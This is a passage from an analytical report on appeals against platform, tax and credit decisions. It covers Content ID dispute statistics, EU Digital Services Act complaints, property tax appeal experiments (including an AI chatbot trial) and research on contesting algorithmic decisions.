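|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | |
| Disputed | 4,180,335 | 0.41% of claims |
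| Taken straight to appeal | 94,343 | 0.01% of claims |
| Disputes that failed | 1,405,147 | 34% of disputes |
| Failed disputes that uploaders appealed | 84,665 | 6% of failed disputes |
| Appeals that failed | 81,833 | 46% of all appeals |
| Failed appeals that uploaders cancelled, or where they deleted the video | 68,347 | 84% of failed appeals |
| Failed appeals that ended in removal | 13,486 | 16% of failed appeals |
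| Counter-notifications | 2,996 | 22% of those removals |

Of the uploaders who lost a dispute, 94% did not appeal, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. When a claimant answered an appeal with a removal request, five in six uploaders gave up. They may have feared a copyright strike, or they may have had a weak case and hoped the claimant would not reply.

### Winning because nobody replied

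Many claimants do not reply to disputes. YouTube counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader if the claimant either releases the claim or lets the 30-day response period run out, according to its *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021). By this definition, uploaders won over 65% of disputes in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. This figure combines releases and lapses, so it does not show how often claimants agreed that their claims were wrong.

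*Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) cites research by Berkowitz on 29 disputed claims, all of which ended in the uploader's favour. Claimants released 8 and let 21 lapse. If all successful disputes in 2025 had split the same way, lapses would account for about 49 of the 67 percentage points and releases for about 19. With that split, uploaders would have won only about 19% of the same disputes if silence had counted in the claimant's favour. The default rule could therefore matter a great deal, although 29 claims are far too few for a reliable estimate.

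A lapse is also weak evidence that the claim was wrong, since a video that earns very little may not be worth an employee's time.

### Accurate matches or deterred uploaders

YouTube treats the low dispute rate as a sign that the system works. It argues that years of tuning have made automatic matching accurate, and that the high success rate of the few disputes shows uploaders have "real recourse". It also points out that in 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims, which rightsholders make themselves when the software has missed something, compared with 0.54% of automated claims.

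The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, drew the opposite conclusion from YouTube's first report, which covered early 2021, arguing that creators are afraid to dispute claims. A dispute can lead to a removal request, removal requests bring strikes, and strikes can lead to the loss of a creator's channel, with no comparable platform to move to. One music reviewer told EFF that it was better to accept every claim and lose most or all of the income from the videos than to spend months fighting.

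YouTube's figures on removal requests, which rightsholders can make without Content ID, give some support to its view. In late 2023, uploaders filed counter-notifications against 7.5% of removals made through the public web form and under 2% of those made through two tools with restricted access. YouTube's reviewers also rejected 6% of requests through the public form as abusive, compared with 1% or fewer through the other two. Uploaders therefore seem to object more often where claims are worse, even though every valid request brings a strike, whichever tool the rightsholder used.

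This is evidence about the relative accuracy of automated and manual claims, and it does not show that automated claims are accurate in absolute terms. The comparison is also limited because YouTube says its software tends to miss very brief uses, which are probably more likely than full copies to qualify as fair use. Those uses are left for rightsholders to claim manually, so manual claims could attract more disputes even if the rightsholders making them were just as careful.

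Interviews show that the deterrence EFF describes affects at least some creators. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We learn through mistakes*, found that most of the creators they interviewed censored or adjusted their work before posting it, partly because they expected punishment and felt unable to use the appeal process. Dispute statistics do not include videos that creators never make. Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, studied creators who instead publish videos contesting the claims against them, which presumably works best for people with a large audience.

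Many uploaders may not care enough to dispute claims. Rightsholders choose to monetise over 90% of claims, which leaves the video online, and an uploader who earns nothing from advertising loses no income. Some professionals also see little reason to dispute. Berklee's *Fair Play* describes a guitar teacher, Fujita, who never disputes claims because the videos are mainly meant to attract students to a paid website. Another musician, Neely, spends many hours on each video and disputes claims despite the delays in payment.

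The best evidence on accuracy is the audit by Arnórsson and colleagues, who uploaded thousands of private videos containing music whose legal status they knew. YouTube's software claimed 55% of the 4,000 copyrighted recordings and identified the right work in 97.9% of those cases. This fits YouTube's account of its matching technology.

But a claim can be invalid even when the match is correct. The researchers also uploaded 790 classical recordings that nobody should have been able to claim, because the compositions were out of copyright and the performers had released the recordings under free licences. Content ID claimed 359 of them, or 45%. It usually identified the composition correctly but always matched the recording to somebody else's. Some claims relied on false information from the claimant, such as one that attributed a piece by Haydn, who died in 1809, to Bartók, who died in 1945.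 YouTube does not require rightsholders to say when a copyright expires and relies mainly on disputes to correct such mistakes, so the low dispute rate leaves many of them uncorrected.

The 45% is for old classical music, which is unusually difficult because many musicians record the same piece and the copyright in the piece has expired, so it is not an error rate for Content ID as a whole. But even if only 1% of the claims made in 2025 were wrong, that would be 25 million claims. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes, so disputes would have corrected at most about 35% of the errors.

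Copyright specialists could largely settle the argument by reviewing a random sample of undisputed claims. YouTube's reading would be right if they found very few errors. If they found many, an experiment could test whether uploaders stay silent out of fear or indifference. YouTube could promise a random group of uploaders that a dispute or appeal would never lead to a strike, and have independent reviewers judge the cases they filed. A large rise in well-founded disputes in that group would support EFF. If disputes barely rose, low stakes or ignorance of the process would be more likely explanations. Dispute rates for channels that already have a strike would also help, since their owners have the most to fear from another.

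### Internal complaints under the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to challenge more than copyright claims, including post removals, account suspensions and "shadow bans", which make a post harder to find without deleting it. People who report illegal content can also challenge a platform's refusal to act. The platform must first review its own decision for free.

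Users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's later count, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, uses the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. These platforms disclosed outcomes for 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of them. The rate varied widely between services.

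| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The overall reversal rate is uncertain because Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without giving their outcomes. Depending on those outcomes, the rate could be anywhere from 28% to 56%. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate", but, like any overturn rate, it covers only contested decisions.

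Online shops have the highest rates. Maynard suggests they often restore a product after a second look, and sellers may also be supplying missing documents, as doctors' offices do in insurance appeals.

YouTube's 9.6% is far below the 67% of Content ID disputes that uploaders win. The two figures cover different decisions and places, and the procedures also differ. YouTube judges the complaints itself, whereas a Content ID dispute succeeds if the claimant doesn't respond for a month. YouTube may also receive an unusual number of hopeless complaints. The DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" complaints, and YouTube accounted for 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions in that half-year, about one for every five complaints it received. Either YouTube receives a very large number of unfounded complaints or it has a low threshold for classifying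 them as unfounded.

European users seem to contest moderation decisions more often than uploaders dispute copyright claims, though the appeal rate is uncertain. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million moderation decisions that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to an EU database in the second half of 2025. The four platforms with the most complaints in Maynard's count received about 38 million, or roughly 6 for every 100 decisions by all eight. This is more than ten times the Content ID rate, but it includes complaints from people who had reported someone else's content. The underlying data are also poor, as Trujillo and colleagues found problems with all eight platforms' reporting. X, for example, submitted almost no decisions for the first 56 days and then worked through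 the backlog, with a median delay of 31 days.

### Out-of-court dispute bodies

A user who is still dissatisfied can seek external review from an out-of-court dispute body. National regulators certify these bodies, and the user picks one that covers the platform and language. The review is usually free or cheap for the user, and the platform pays all the fees if the user wins, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Platforms must engage "in good faith", but the rulings do not bind them.

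Very few people take a rejected complaint to a dispute body. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had rejected. Many users may not know the option exists. The DSA requires platforms to make it easy to find, but Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin, says they have left it Europe's "best-kept-secret".

Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* reports that the Centre received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026 and found over 12,000 of them eligible. There were nine times as many eligible cases in the last month as in the first. When the Centre's reviewers could see the removed post, they overturned 52% of removals. They also overturned 70% of more than 1,400 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech.

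Over half of the complaints came from people whose accounts were suspended or restricted. More than 5,000 of these cases were eligible, but by the end of March the Centre had received enough evidence to assess fewer than 150. When a platform does not send the content, the Centre rules for the user by default, and it had issued more than 7,000 such rulings. Its chief executive, Thomas Hughes, said platforms often blame "operational limitations", but a YouTube spokesperson said in The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* (2025) that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data.

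Default rulings make the success rate of external review hard to interpret. In Maynard's count, 85.5% of out-of-court rulings went against the platform. The European Commission had reported 52% for the first half of 2025, based on disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Defaults could explain much of the difference if platforms included them in their later reports. For example, if 70% of rulings were defaults against the platform and reviewers overturned half of the remaining decisions, 85% of all rulings would go against the platform.

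When a user wins by default, the platform may ignore the ruling, which contains no finding on the merits that might persuade it to comply. Even rulings on the merits have had mixed results. Meta restored a Czech photographer's nude image, in which the nipples were already blurred, after the Centre recommended it. But a TikTok video with a fake AI voiceover about the war in Ukraine was still online weeks after the Centre found that it broke TikTok's rules. Several of 20 racist Instagram comments were also still online.

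Most of the Centre's eligible disputes came from France, followed by Belgium, Italy, Spain and Germany. Relative to population, Belgium came first, followed by Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia. This ranking may not reflect how often ordinary users file disputes, because campaign groups filed large batches of hate speech cases, and two of the most active, Media Diversity Institute Global and digiQ, are based in Belgium and Slovakia. Germany also has its own dispute bodies, so the Centre's figures probably understate how often Germans use their right to dispute decisions.

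These groups appeal repeatedly, but they are not the wealthy parties protecting their own interests that people usually associate with repeat appeals. A racist post that stays online may harm thousands of people without giving any one of them enough reason to appeal. An organisation can appeal for them, and it learns to select cases that are likely to succeed. This selection is one reason not to read the 70% as the share of all rejected hate speech reports that platforms got wrong.

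Meta has an external reviewer, the Oversight Board. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes the board as clearly not scalable but able to review a small number of high-impact cases in great detail. The board has repeatedly examined decisions that Meta had already corrected, to find out what went wrong in the process. These reviews don't further help the person who appealed, but they may prevent the same mistake in other cases.

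### How friction changes the figures

The systems described so far differ in almost everything that affects an overturn rate.

| System | Who decides | Effect of silence from the other side | What may deter the appellant | Decided for the appellant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID dispute, 2025 | The claimant | Appellant wins after 30 days | Possible removal and strike | 67% |
| DSA internal complaint, late 2025 | The platform | Does not arise | Suspension for repeated unfounded complaints | 39% |
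| DSA out-of-court dispute, late 2025 | An independent body | Appellant can win by default | Extra effort, sometimes a small fee | 85.5% |

The effort of filing also affects who appeals. TSPA says that when an appeal takes a single click, many more users will file one, even if it is unlikely to succeed. Asking them to read the rules first reduces the number of weak appeals, and a longer form deters people who don't think the result is worth the trouble.

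Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and its appeal reviewers always decide correctly. If appealing requires a long form, 20 people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 10 whose posts broke the rules. If it requires only pressing a button, 60 people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 180 whose posts broke the rules.

| | Long form | One click |
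|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 30 | 240 |
| Decisions overturned | 20 | 60 |
| Overturn rate | 67% | 25% |
| Correction rate | 20% | 60% |
| Reviews needed per correction | 1.5 | 4 |

The one-click system has a much lower overturn rate, although the initial decisions and the reviewers are the same in both systems. It corrects three times as many errors, but the platform has to pay for eight times as many reviews. Overturn rates from platforms with different forms therefore cannot be compared directly to judge the quality of initial decisions or the harshness of reviewers, and a platform can raise or lower the rate it reports by redesigning the form.

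Making appeals harder does not always screen out the weakest cases. TSPA notes that complex processes deter users because they find it hard to write a convincing argument and doubt that anyone will listen. Neither reason has much to do with whether they are right. If a longer form deterred two-thirds of the 240 people above regardless of merit, 80 would appeal and 20 would win. The overturn rate would still be 25%, but the correction rate would fall from 60% to 20%. In Medicare Advantage, the overturn rate held steady as appeals became more common, which suggests that the barriers there were not screening out weak cases either.

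A platform can test this by randomly assigning each user one of the two forms and looking at the additional appeals that the easier one attracts. In the table, the button brings in 210 more appeals, of which 40, or 19%, succeed. That is about five reviews for each success, which may be too many to restore a holiday photo but would be well worth doing to reopen someone's business account.

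## What an appeal costs and what help changes

Besides filling in a form, a person who appeals has to find out that an appeal is possible, collect evidence, wait, and perhaps argue with an official. Whether they bother depends on how the time and effort compare with what they expect to win.

### The decision to file

In the version given by Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, a person files if

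p × G > C,

where p is the person's own estimate of the chance of success, G is the gain if they succeed, and C is the cost of appealing. Someone who does not know that they can appeal faces, in effect, an infinite cost.

To describe the burden of appealing, Holz and colleagues draw on the public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who divide "administrative burden" into learning about a process, complying with it and coping with the stress. The example below splits compliance into paperwork, fees and time, with an hour valued at $25. All the figures are invented except the $15 fee, which Florida charges for a property tax appeal.

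| Cost | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Two hours finding out how to appeal | $50 |
| Paperwork | Three hours collecting evidence and filling in the form | $75 |
| Fee | Payment to file | $15 |
| Time | Two hours on calls or at a hearing | $50 |
| Stress | What the person would pay to avoid the worry | $40 |
| Total | | $230 |

If an appeal costs $230, someone who stands to recover $7,500 should file if the chance of success is above about 3% (230 / 7,500). Someone who stands to recover $75 should not file even if success is certain, because winning would leave them $155 worse off. Abolishing the fee and halving every other cost would still leave a cost of $107.50. If the chance of success is 70%, the cost has to fall below $52.50 before this person has a reason to appeal.

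People therefore have reason to file weak cases when a lot is at stake, and they leave strong ones alone when little is. A fault that overcharges 100,000 people by $75 each costs them $7.5 million in total, and people appealing on these terms would recover almost none of it.

### Putting a price on the effort

*My Taxes are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2020) estimated the cost of an appeal in Dallas County, Texas, where filing is free. In 2020, 8.4% of owners of single-family homes filed for themselves, and a similar share filed through an agent. About 70% of those who filed for themselves succeeded and saved an average of $485 in the first year, so an appeal was worth about $338 on average, before costs.

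The estimate of the cost combines two results. The first is how strongly owners respond to money, which can be measured because Texas law limits the annual increase in the taxable value of a main home to 10%. If the limit for a home is $220,000 and the county values it at $230,000, the owner pays tax on $220,000, so the first $10,000 of any reduction in the county's value saves nothing. Each $10,000 by which the county's value exceeded the limit cut the possible saving by about $209 and the filing rate by about 4.5 percentage points, or 2.14 points per $100 of saving. Homes to which the limit did not apply showed no such drop.

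In an experiment with 78,462 households, 50,394 chosen at random received one of two letters. The basic letter explained how to file an appeal and pointed to a website with step-by-step instructions. The fuller letter added a ready-made argument, with the address, sale date and price of a similar nearby home that had sold for less than the county's valuation of the recipient's home. Without a letter, 8.7% of households filed. The basic letter raised the rate by 1.8 percentage points and the fuller one by 3.5.

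Nathan and colleagues estimated that only about 70% of recipients read their letter, which implies an effect of about 5 percentage points among those who did. About $232 in extra savings would produce the same increase. They treat the $232 as a minimum, because owners who used the letter still had to file the form and deal with the county.

The $232 estimate assumes that owners who respond to money are like those who respond to help, and it depends heavily on the estimated response to money. *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) reports a later experiment in the same county, in which an extra $100 of expected savings raised filing by only 1.3 points. That response would make the letter worth about $383. Owners in the later sample were much keener to appeal, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but "a few hundred dollars" is a safer conclusion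 than $232. Either figure is similar to the $338 that an average appeal was worth, which helps to explain why most owners did not file even though filing was free.

The letters did more than remind people, since the basic letter worked about as well for households that had just received an official valuation notice as for those that had not. Some recipients of the fuller letter also copied the value it suggested. Among households that filed online, 3% of those sent no letter entered almost exactly that value, and the share was about 15 percentage points higher among those sent the fuller letter.

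About 75% of the additional appeals prompted by the fuller letter succeeded, close to the 78% in the group without letters, so the help did not bring in many hopeless cases. But an appeal counted as successful if the county lowered the valuation, even if the original valuation was not too high. To write the letters, the researchers' software searched for a similar home that had sold for 5–20% less than the county's figure, and it could often find one even for a correctly valued home. Owners in Dallas also appealed when an independent estimate put their home above the county's valuation. Officials at several Texas appraisal districts told the researchers that owners use appeals as an excuse to complain about high taxes. The experiment therefore shows that the letters help more owners get reductions, but not that they make valuations more accurate.

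Telling people how often others appeal seems to have little effect. In the 2025 study, learning the appeal rate among the richest 1% of households, or among owners of similar homes, did not make people more likely to file. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted that it would. This suggests that notices should state the likely saving and leave out how often others appeal.

### Information, a guide and insurance in Indianapolis

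In Indianapolis, Holz and colleagues tested which obstacles keep different groups from appealing. They invited 80,000 homeowners to an online survey in 2022 and another 80,000 in 2023, and 1,844 took part. All of them learned, or were reminded by the survey, that they could appeal. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups:

- The control group received nothing more.
- The information group learned the average results of appeals in the county. In 2022, for example, 73% succeeded, and successful owners saved an average of 22% of their tax.
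- The guide group received the same information, a choice of five comparable homes to use as evidence, and a completed form with instructions.
- The insurance group received all of this and, if they filed, a one-in-four chance of a guaranteed $75. If the county cut a winner's bill by less than $75, the researchers paid the difference.

The table adds the estimated effect of each treatment to the control group's filing rate. The figures for women and men leave out couples.

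| Group | Black and Hispanic owners | Other owners | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.1% | 7.3% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Information | 8.3% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 11.2% |
| Guide | 35.5% | 40.9% | 44.0% | 38.0% |
| Insurance | 50.0% | 40.0% | 42.9% | 41.3% |

The guide had by far the largest effect. In the control group, 36% of owners said they wanted to appeal but 7% did. This difference was greatest among Black and Hispanic owners, 56% of whom wanted to appeal. The guide worked for them mainly by helping those who already wanted to appeal. It did not close the racial gap, because it helped other owners at least as much.

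Information alone raised filing by about 11 points among women and had no clear effect among men. Women may have underestimated what an appeal was worth, although the difference between women and men could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Insurance raised filing by a further 14 points among Black and Hispanic owners and had no additional effect on others. Holz and colleagues attribute this to perceived discrimination. An owner who expects the average result expects far more than $75 from the county. The insurance should therefore matter only to owners who expect much less than average, perhaps because they think the county will treat them unfairly. The researchers found no similar pattern when they compared owners by home value, education, knowledge of appeals or attitude to risk.

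This explanation is possible, but it fits poorly with two other findings. Before the treatments, Black and Hispanic owners put their own chance of success at 41% on average, compared with 31% for other owners, and they expected larger reductions. The insurance was also worth at most $18.75 on average (a quarter of $75). At the Dallas rate of 2.14 points per $100, that should have raised filing by less than half a point. The offer may have worked in another way, such as by making the researchers' encouragement more convincing. Each group also had only 40 to 90 Black and Hispanic owners, so the 14-point estimate is rough.

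### Whether the extra appeals succeeded

Holz and colleagues measured success only for the 983 owners who took part in 2022. Among owners who were not Black or Hispanic, those who received the guide or the insurance were about twice as likely as those in the control group to have won a reduction by March 2023. Black and Hispanic owners also filed more appeals, but showed no significant increase in successful ones. The same was true of women, while men did win more appeals. The researchers conclude that appeals are not an effective way to correct biased valuations and may worsen inequality.

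The data are too limited to support so strong a conclusion. The county had decided only about a third of the appeals by then. If the 2022 participants resembled the full sample, about 45 Black and Hispanic owners received the guide without insurance. About 16 of them would have filed, and the county would have decided about five of those appeals. At the average success rate of 73%, they would have won about four, compared with about 24 wins for the other owners who received the guide without insurance. With these numbers, we would expect a significant result for one group and not the other even if the county treated everyone alike.

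Differences in evidence do not obviously explain the result either. Owners of different races made similar choices from the five comparable homes on offer. But those five may have been less persuasive in some neighbourhoods because fewer homes had sold there. The final outcomes for both years would be much better evidence.

### Asking the assessor for help

The researchers also tested how officials respond to people who need help. Posing as homeowners, they sent six emails to the assessor in each of 410 counties in several states, asking how to appeal. The senders' first names suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Half the emails mentioned evidence that the valuation was too high.

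Assessors answered 42% of the emails. They replied to 45% of those from white senders, 44% from Hispanic senders and 37% from Black senders, and to 44% of those from men and 40% from women. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the counties' characteristics cannot explain these differences, which are good evidence that the names affected whether people got help.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the assessors' motives. Holz and colleagues reason that an assessor who ignores Black owners because they seem less likely to have a valid complaint should reply to them more often when the email mentions evidence. Mentioning evidence did not narrow the gap in reply rates between Black and white senders, and the researchers take this as a sign of hostility. But it barely raised the overall reply rate, so the assessors may have given it no weight. In that case, the test cannot distinguish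 hostility from a low opinion of the sender's case. Names such as Latoya and Jermaine may also suggest class, not only race, and the researchers used only two names for each combination of race and sex.

An unanswered email does not show that an assessor would reject an appeal unfairly. Avenancio-León and Howard point out that most assessors probably do not know an owner's race, although an appeal form carries a name. An agency could remove most of the difference in replies by automatically sending every enquirer the form, deadline and instructions, without having to settle the question of motive. That would also help the majority whose emails got no answer.

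### A chatbot as the helper

*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI chatbot with 645 households in Dallas County. All of them could use a website with filing instructions and evidence about their own home, and a random half also got the chatbot. Of the households with the chatbot, 78% started a conversation. The share that filed without a human agent was 50.5% with the chatbot and 41.4% without it.

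Since households without the chatbot already had a guide, the 9.1 points measure what conversation adds to good written help. Transcripts and browsing records suggest that the chatbot helped people judge the information in front of them. For example, it helped them work out which nearby homes best supported their case, according to a summary of *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*. People with the chatbot spent about 17 minutes on the site, compared with 12 for the others, and uploaded their own evidence more often.

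The sample was small and unusually motivated. The researchers mailed 45,200 postcards, and only about 1.4% of the households they contacted were in the analysis. The reported p-value of 0.021 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 17 points. The summary calls the effect nearly double that of the Dallas letters, but those letters went to ordinary households, whose filing rate was under 9%.

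The increase was smaller for owners with less education, cheaper homes, or a minority background. The researchers consider this suggestive evidence that the chatbot widened existing gaps, but they acknowledge that the differences are imprecise and not always statistically significant. All three comparisons point the same way, but they are not independent, because owners with less education are also more likely to have cheaper homes.

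The 41.4% and 50.5% are filing rates, so they do not show whether the additional appeals succeeded. The trial's registration, *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz, 2026), lists filing as the main outcome and success among the further outcomes the team could study using county records. The additional appeals should succeed about as often as the others if the chatbot mostly helped people recognise a good case, and less often if it mostly made people more confident.

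### Paid help

An agent who works for a share of the savings takes on most of the cost of appealing and the risk of losing. In Texas, property tax agents charge a flat fee, a percentage of the savings, or both, and Nathan and colleagues report percentages as high as 50%. At 50%, the deal is worth taking if the owner's half of the expected saving outweighs the trouble of signing the contract.

The agent makes a similar calculation. With a 70% chance of success and a 50% share, an appeal worth $7,500 earns the agent $2,625 on average, and one worth $75 earns about $26. An agent who spends an hour on each case will look for clients with expensive properties, but one who uses software to fill in the forms may accept almost anybody. That includes people with weak cases, because the agent loses so little when an appeal fails.

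Flat fees work badly when little money is at stake. One Texas firm charged $139 for homes valued below $200,000 and $305 for those between $200,000 and $500,000. *Why I Walked Away From the Dallas Morning News* (Goodrich, 2026) criticises that newspaper's $69 service, though Goodrich is not a neutral reviewer, since he runs a rival agency and is promoting a free alternative. Even at $69, someone with a 70% chance of saving $75 would lose about $16 on average.

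Agents also turn one-time appellants into repeat ones. Many Texas contracts run for years, and the agent files automatically until the owner submits a form to end the arrangement. Of owners who appealed through an agent in 2019, 63% did so again in 2020, compared with only 29% of those who filed for themselves. The owner no longer has to notice a wrong valuation, learn the rules or remember the deadline. An ordinary household thus gets some of the advantages that Galanter attributed to repeat players, in exchange for part of every reduction. Because filing is automatic, an appeal may not be evidence that the owner thought the valuation was wrong.

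AI services that write health insurance appeals mainly reduce the paperwork. A patient supplies the denial letter and medical records, and the software drafts an argument based on the policy and the medical evidence. In the example at the start of this section, cutting the paperwork cost from $75 to $15 would lower the total from $230 to $170, which is still too much for a $75 bill. An appeal of a $7,500 bill was already worth filing, so the service matters more there if it improves the chance of winning. It cannot supply a test result that the doctor never sent, and a patient who does not know the subject may not notice if the software invents a citation.

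### Credit reports and cheap mass filing

US consumers can dispute an entry on their credit report for free. The credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything it cannot verify. A person can therefore win because the other side does not respond, as with copyright claims on YouTube.

Credit-repair firms send disputes on behalf of paying customers. If a standard letter costs $2 to send and removing an entry is worth $100 to the customer, a 2% chance of success is enough to cover the cost. Deleting an accurate record of a missed payment helps the customer as much as deleting a false one, so a firm has little reason to send only well-founded disputes. Mass filing can correct errors that individuals would not have disputed themselves, but it can also make real errors harder to find among the disputes over accurate entries.

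Credit report disputes follow the opposite pattern to property tax appeals. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, found in 2021 that disputes were far more common among people in majority Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, younger people and those with low credit scores. Its data covered car loans, student loans and credit cards opened between 2012 and 2019. People in majority Black areas were more than twice as likely as those in majority white areas to have a dispute on their credit report, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Reports Consumers in Minority Neighborhoods More Likely to Have Disputes* (2021).

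The formula offers one explanation. The tax saving from an appeal tends to grow with the value of the home, so richer owners have more to gain. A false entry on a credit report probably does more harm to someone who has a low score and needs a loan than to someone with an excellent score. Since filing is free and poorer people have more at stake, we should expect them to file more credit disputes. Their low appeal rates in other systems therefore need not reflect a general reluctance to complain.

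The difference between neighbourhoods may also arise because reports on people in these neighbourhoods contain more errors, or because credit-repair firms find more customers there. The regulator counted accounts with a dispute flag, which does not show who wrote the dispute or whether it was justified. Like the Cook County Treasurer's figures, its data describe neighbourhoods, not individual residents. The CDIA, the credit reporting industry's trade association, called the report misleading and pointed out that credit reports do not record race. That is a reason for caution about individuals, but the difference between neighbourhoods remains. Comparing the results of disputes about the same kind of entry, with and without a credit-repair firm, would help to separate these explanations.

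### More appeals for the same reviewers

AI may make mass filing easy in systems where each appeal used to take hours. The summary of *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* cites a survey in which 40% of Texas homeowners who had appealed without an agent said they had used a general-purpose AI tool such as ChatGPT. Many of these owners would have filed anyway, so the figure does not mean that AI caused 40% of those appeals.

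The chatbot experiment is better evidence than rising caseloads that AI increases filing, but it measured households' behaviour, not the county's workload. Rising caseloads alone are hard to attribute to AI. Appeals in Medicare Advantage, for example, became more common between 2019 and 2024, a period that began before the public had such chatbots.

Even a moderate increase in appeals could reduce the time that a reviewing body with fixed staff has for each one. In the experiment, filing rose by about 22%. If appeals in Cook County rose by that much, analysts' average time per appeal would fall from 7.5 minutes to about six. Reviewers might then miss more errors, which would offset some of the benefit of easier filing.

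Reviewing bodies can also simplify their procedures to handle more appeals without turning people away. During the pandemic in 2020, single board members in Dallas County heard cases by phone, instead of the usual panels of three meeting owners in person. That year the county informally settled 44% of the appeals that owners filed for themselves, while 35% went to a formal hearing and owners withdrew or the county dismissed the rest. But if a body settles by giving a small reduction to everyone who files, it rewards people for filing, whether or not they are right, and in property tax other owners pay for the reductions.

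Measures that discourage weak appeals can also block good ones. A fee deters people with $75 at stake before it deters a company with a weak case worth $7,500. Suspending people who file too many unfounded appeals, as online platforms may do in the EU, addresses high-volume filing more directly, but it could also affect an agent or charity that files for many people with good cases. Fluent writing used to give reviewers some hint of how much effort an appellant had made, but with AI a weak case can read as well as a strong one. Asking appellants for specific facts and documents should therefore be more useful than asking for a persuasive letter.

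### People who help others contest

Some people need more than a guide or a well-written letter. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala et al., 2024) examines how people pursue affordable housing in the Boston area and land deeds in a mostly rural area near Chennai, India. Neither system used algorithms. The researchers wanted to learn how people contest decisions before agencies introduce algorithms.

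Harvard CRCS's project summary, *Contestability on the Margins*, reports on interviews with 44 people, including applicants, officials, lawyers, social workers and charity workers. An explanation of a refusal was necessary but rarely enough. Applicants feared the consequences of complaining, did not know the law, or could not put their case in a way that officials found convincing. In India, officials sometimes ignored applicants. Access to a human reviewer did not solve these problems, because the applicant still had to influence someone with far more power.

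Intermediaries did much to make challenges possible. They reassured applicants, helped them build a case and pressed officials to reply. The researchers call this "accompaniment", a term from the physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer for open-ended support that continues until the person who needs it considers the task finished. In terms of the formula, an intermediary reduces the learning, paperwork and stress involved in an appeal and probably raises the chance of success. The clinics that appeal for their patients do something similar when enough money is at stake.

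Finding an intermediary was an obstacle in the US, where many applicants did not know whom to call. In the Indian area, charity workers went door to door. The researchers therefore suggest that agencies ask applicants whether they want someone to contact them, instead of just printing a phone number, and that governments fund intermediaries to seek people out.

The interviews show how this help works but do not measure how many more people appeal or win because of it. The researchers reached applicants in India through a charity that supports them, so the interviews may underrepresent people who had no help. An experiment like the one in Indianapolis could compare a human helper with a guide and show whether the helper's effect justifies the much higher cost.

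Karusala and colleagues also found procedures that made some appeals unnecessary. In the US, housing applicants with a criminal record had the right to explain their circumstances before they could be refused. The researchers suggest that an algorithm could likewise prompt applicants for missing information when a case is close to the threshold, so that they can supply it without having to contest a decision.

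## What the appellant can see and who decides the appeal

Help with filing is of limited use to people who cannot find out whether the decision was wrong. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan, and the letter gives only the applicant's risk score, 0.73. A better letter would add that the bank refuses anyone above 0.70 and that the main reason was a high ratio of debt payments to income. That would explain the refusal, but it would not give the applicant a way to show that the refusal was a mistake.

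The applicant needs evidence for that. For example, the bank's file might list a monthly income of $3,000 and debt payments of $1,400, a ratio of 47%. An applicant who sees these figures may notice that $500 of the payments belong to a stranger with the same name, so the true ratio is 30%. Nobody could have found this error by reading the letter, even though it accurately described how the software reached its decision.

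*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that research and regulation have concentrated on explanations and neglected evidence. Evidence can help appellants check whether the inputs and processing were accurate, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test how the system responds to different inputs.

*Contestability*, by Bellovin, quotes a similar principle from the US Supreme Court in 1959, that if the government seriously injures someone on the basis of factual findings, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), Michigan had refused people welfare because a database wrongly listed them as wanted for felonies, and they won on due process grounds. Bellovin adds that access to source code may be necessary but is not enough, since even developers struggle to explain AI systems' output. The constitutional rule binds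 governments, so it would not help the loan applicant against a private bank.

### Evidence and outcomes in 168 legal cases

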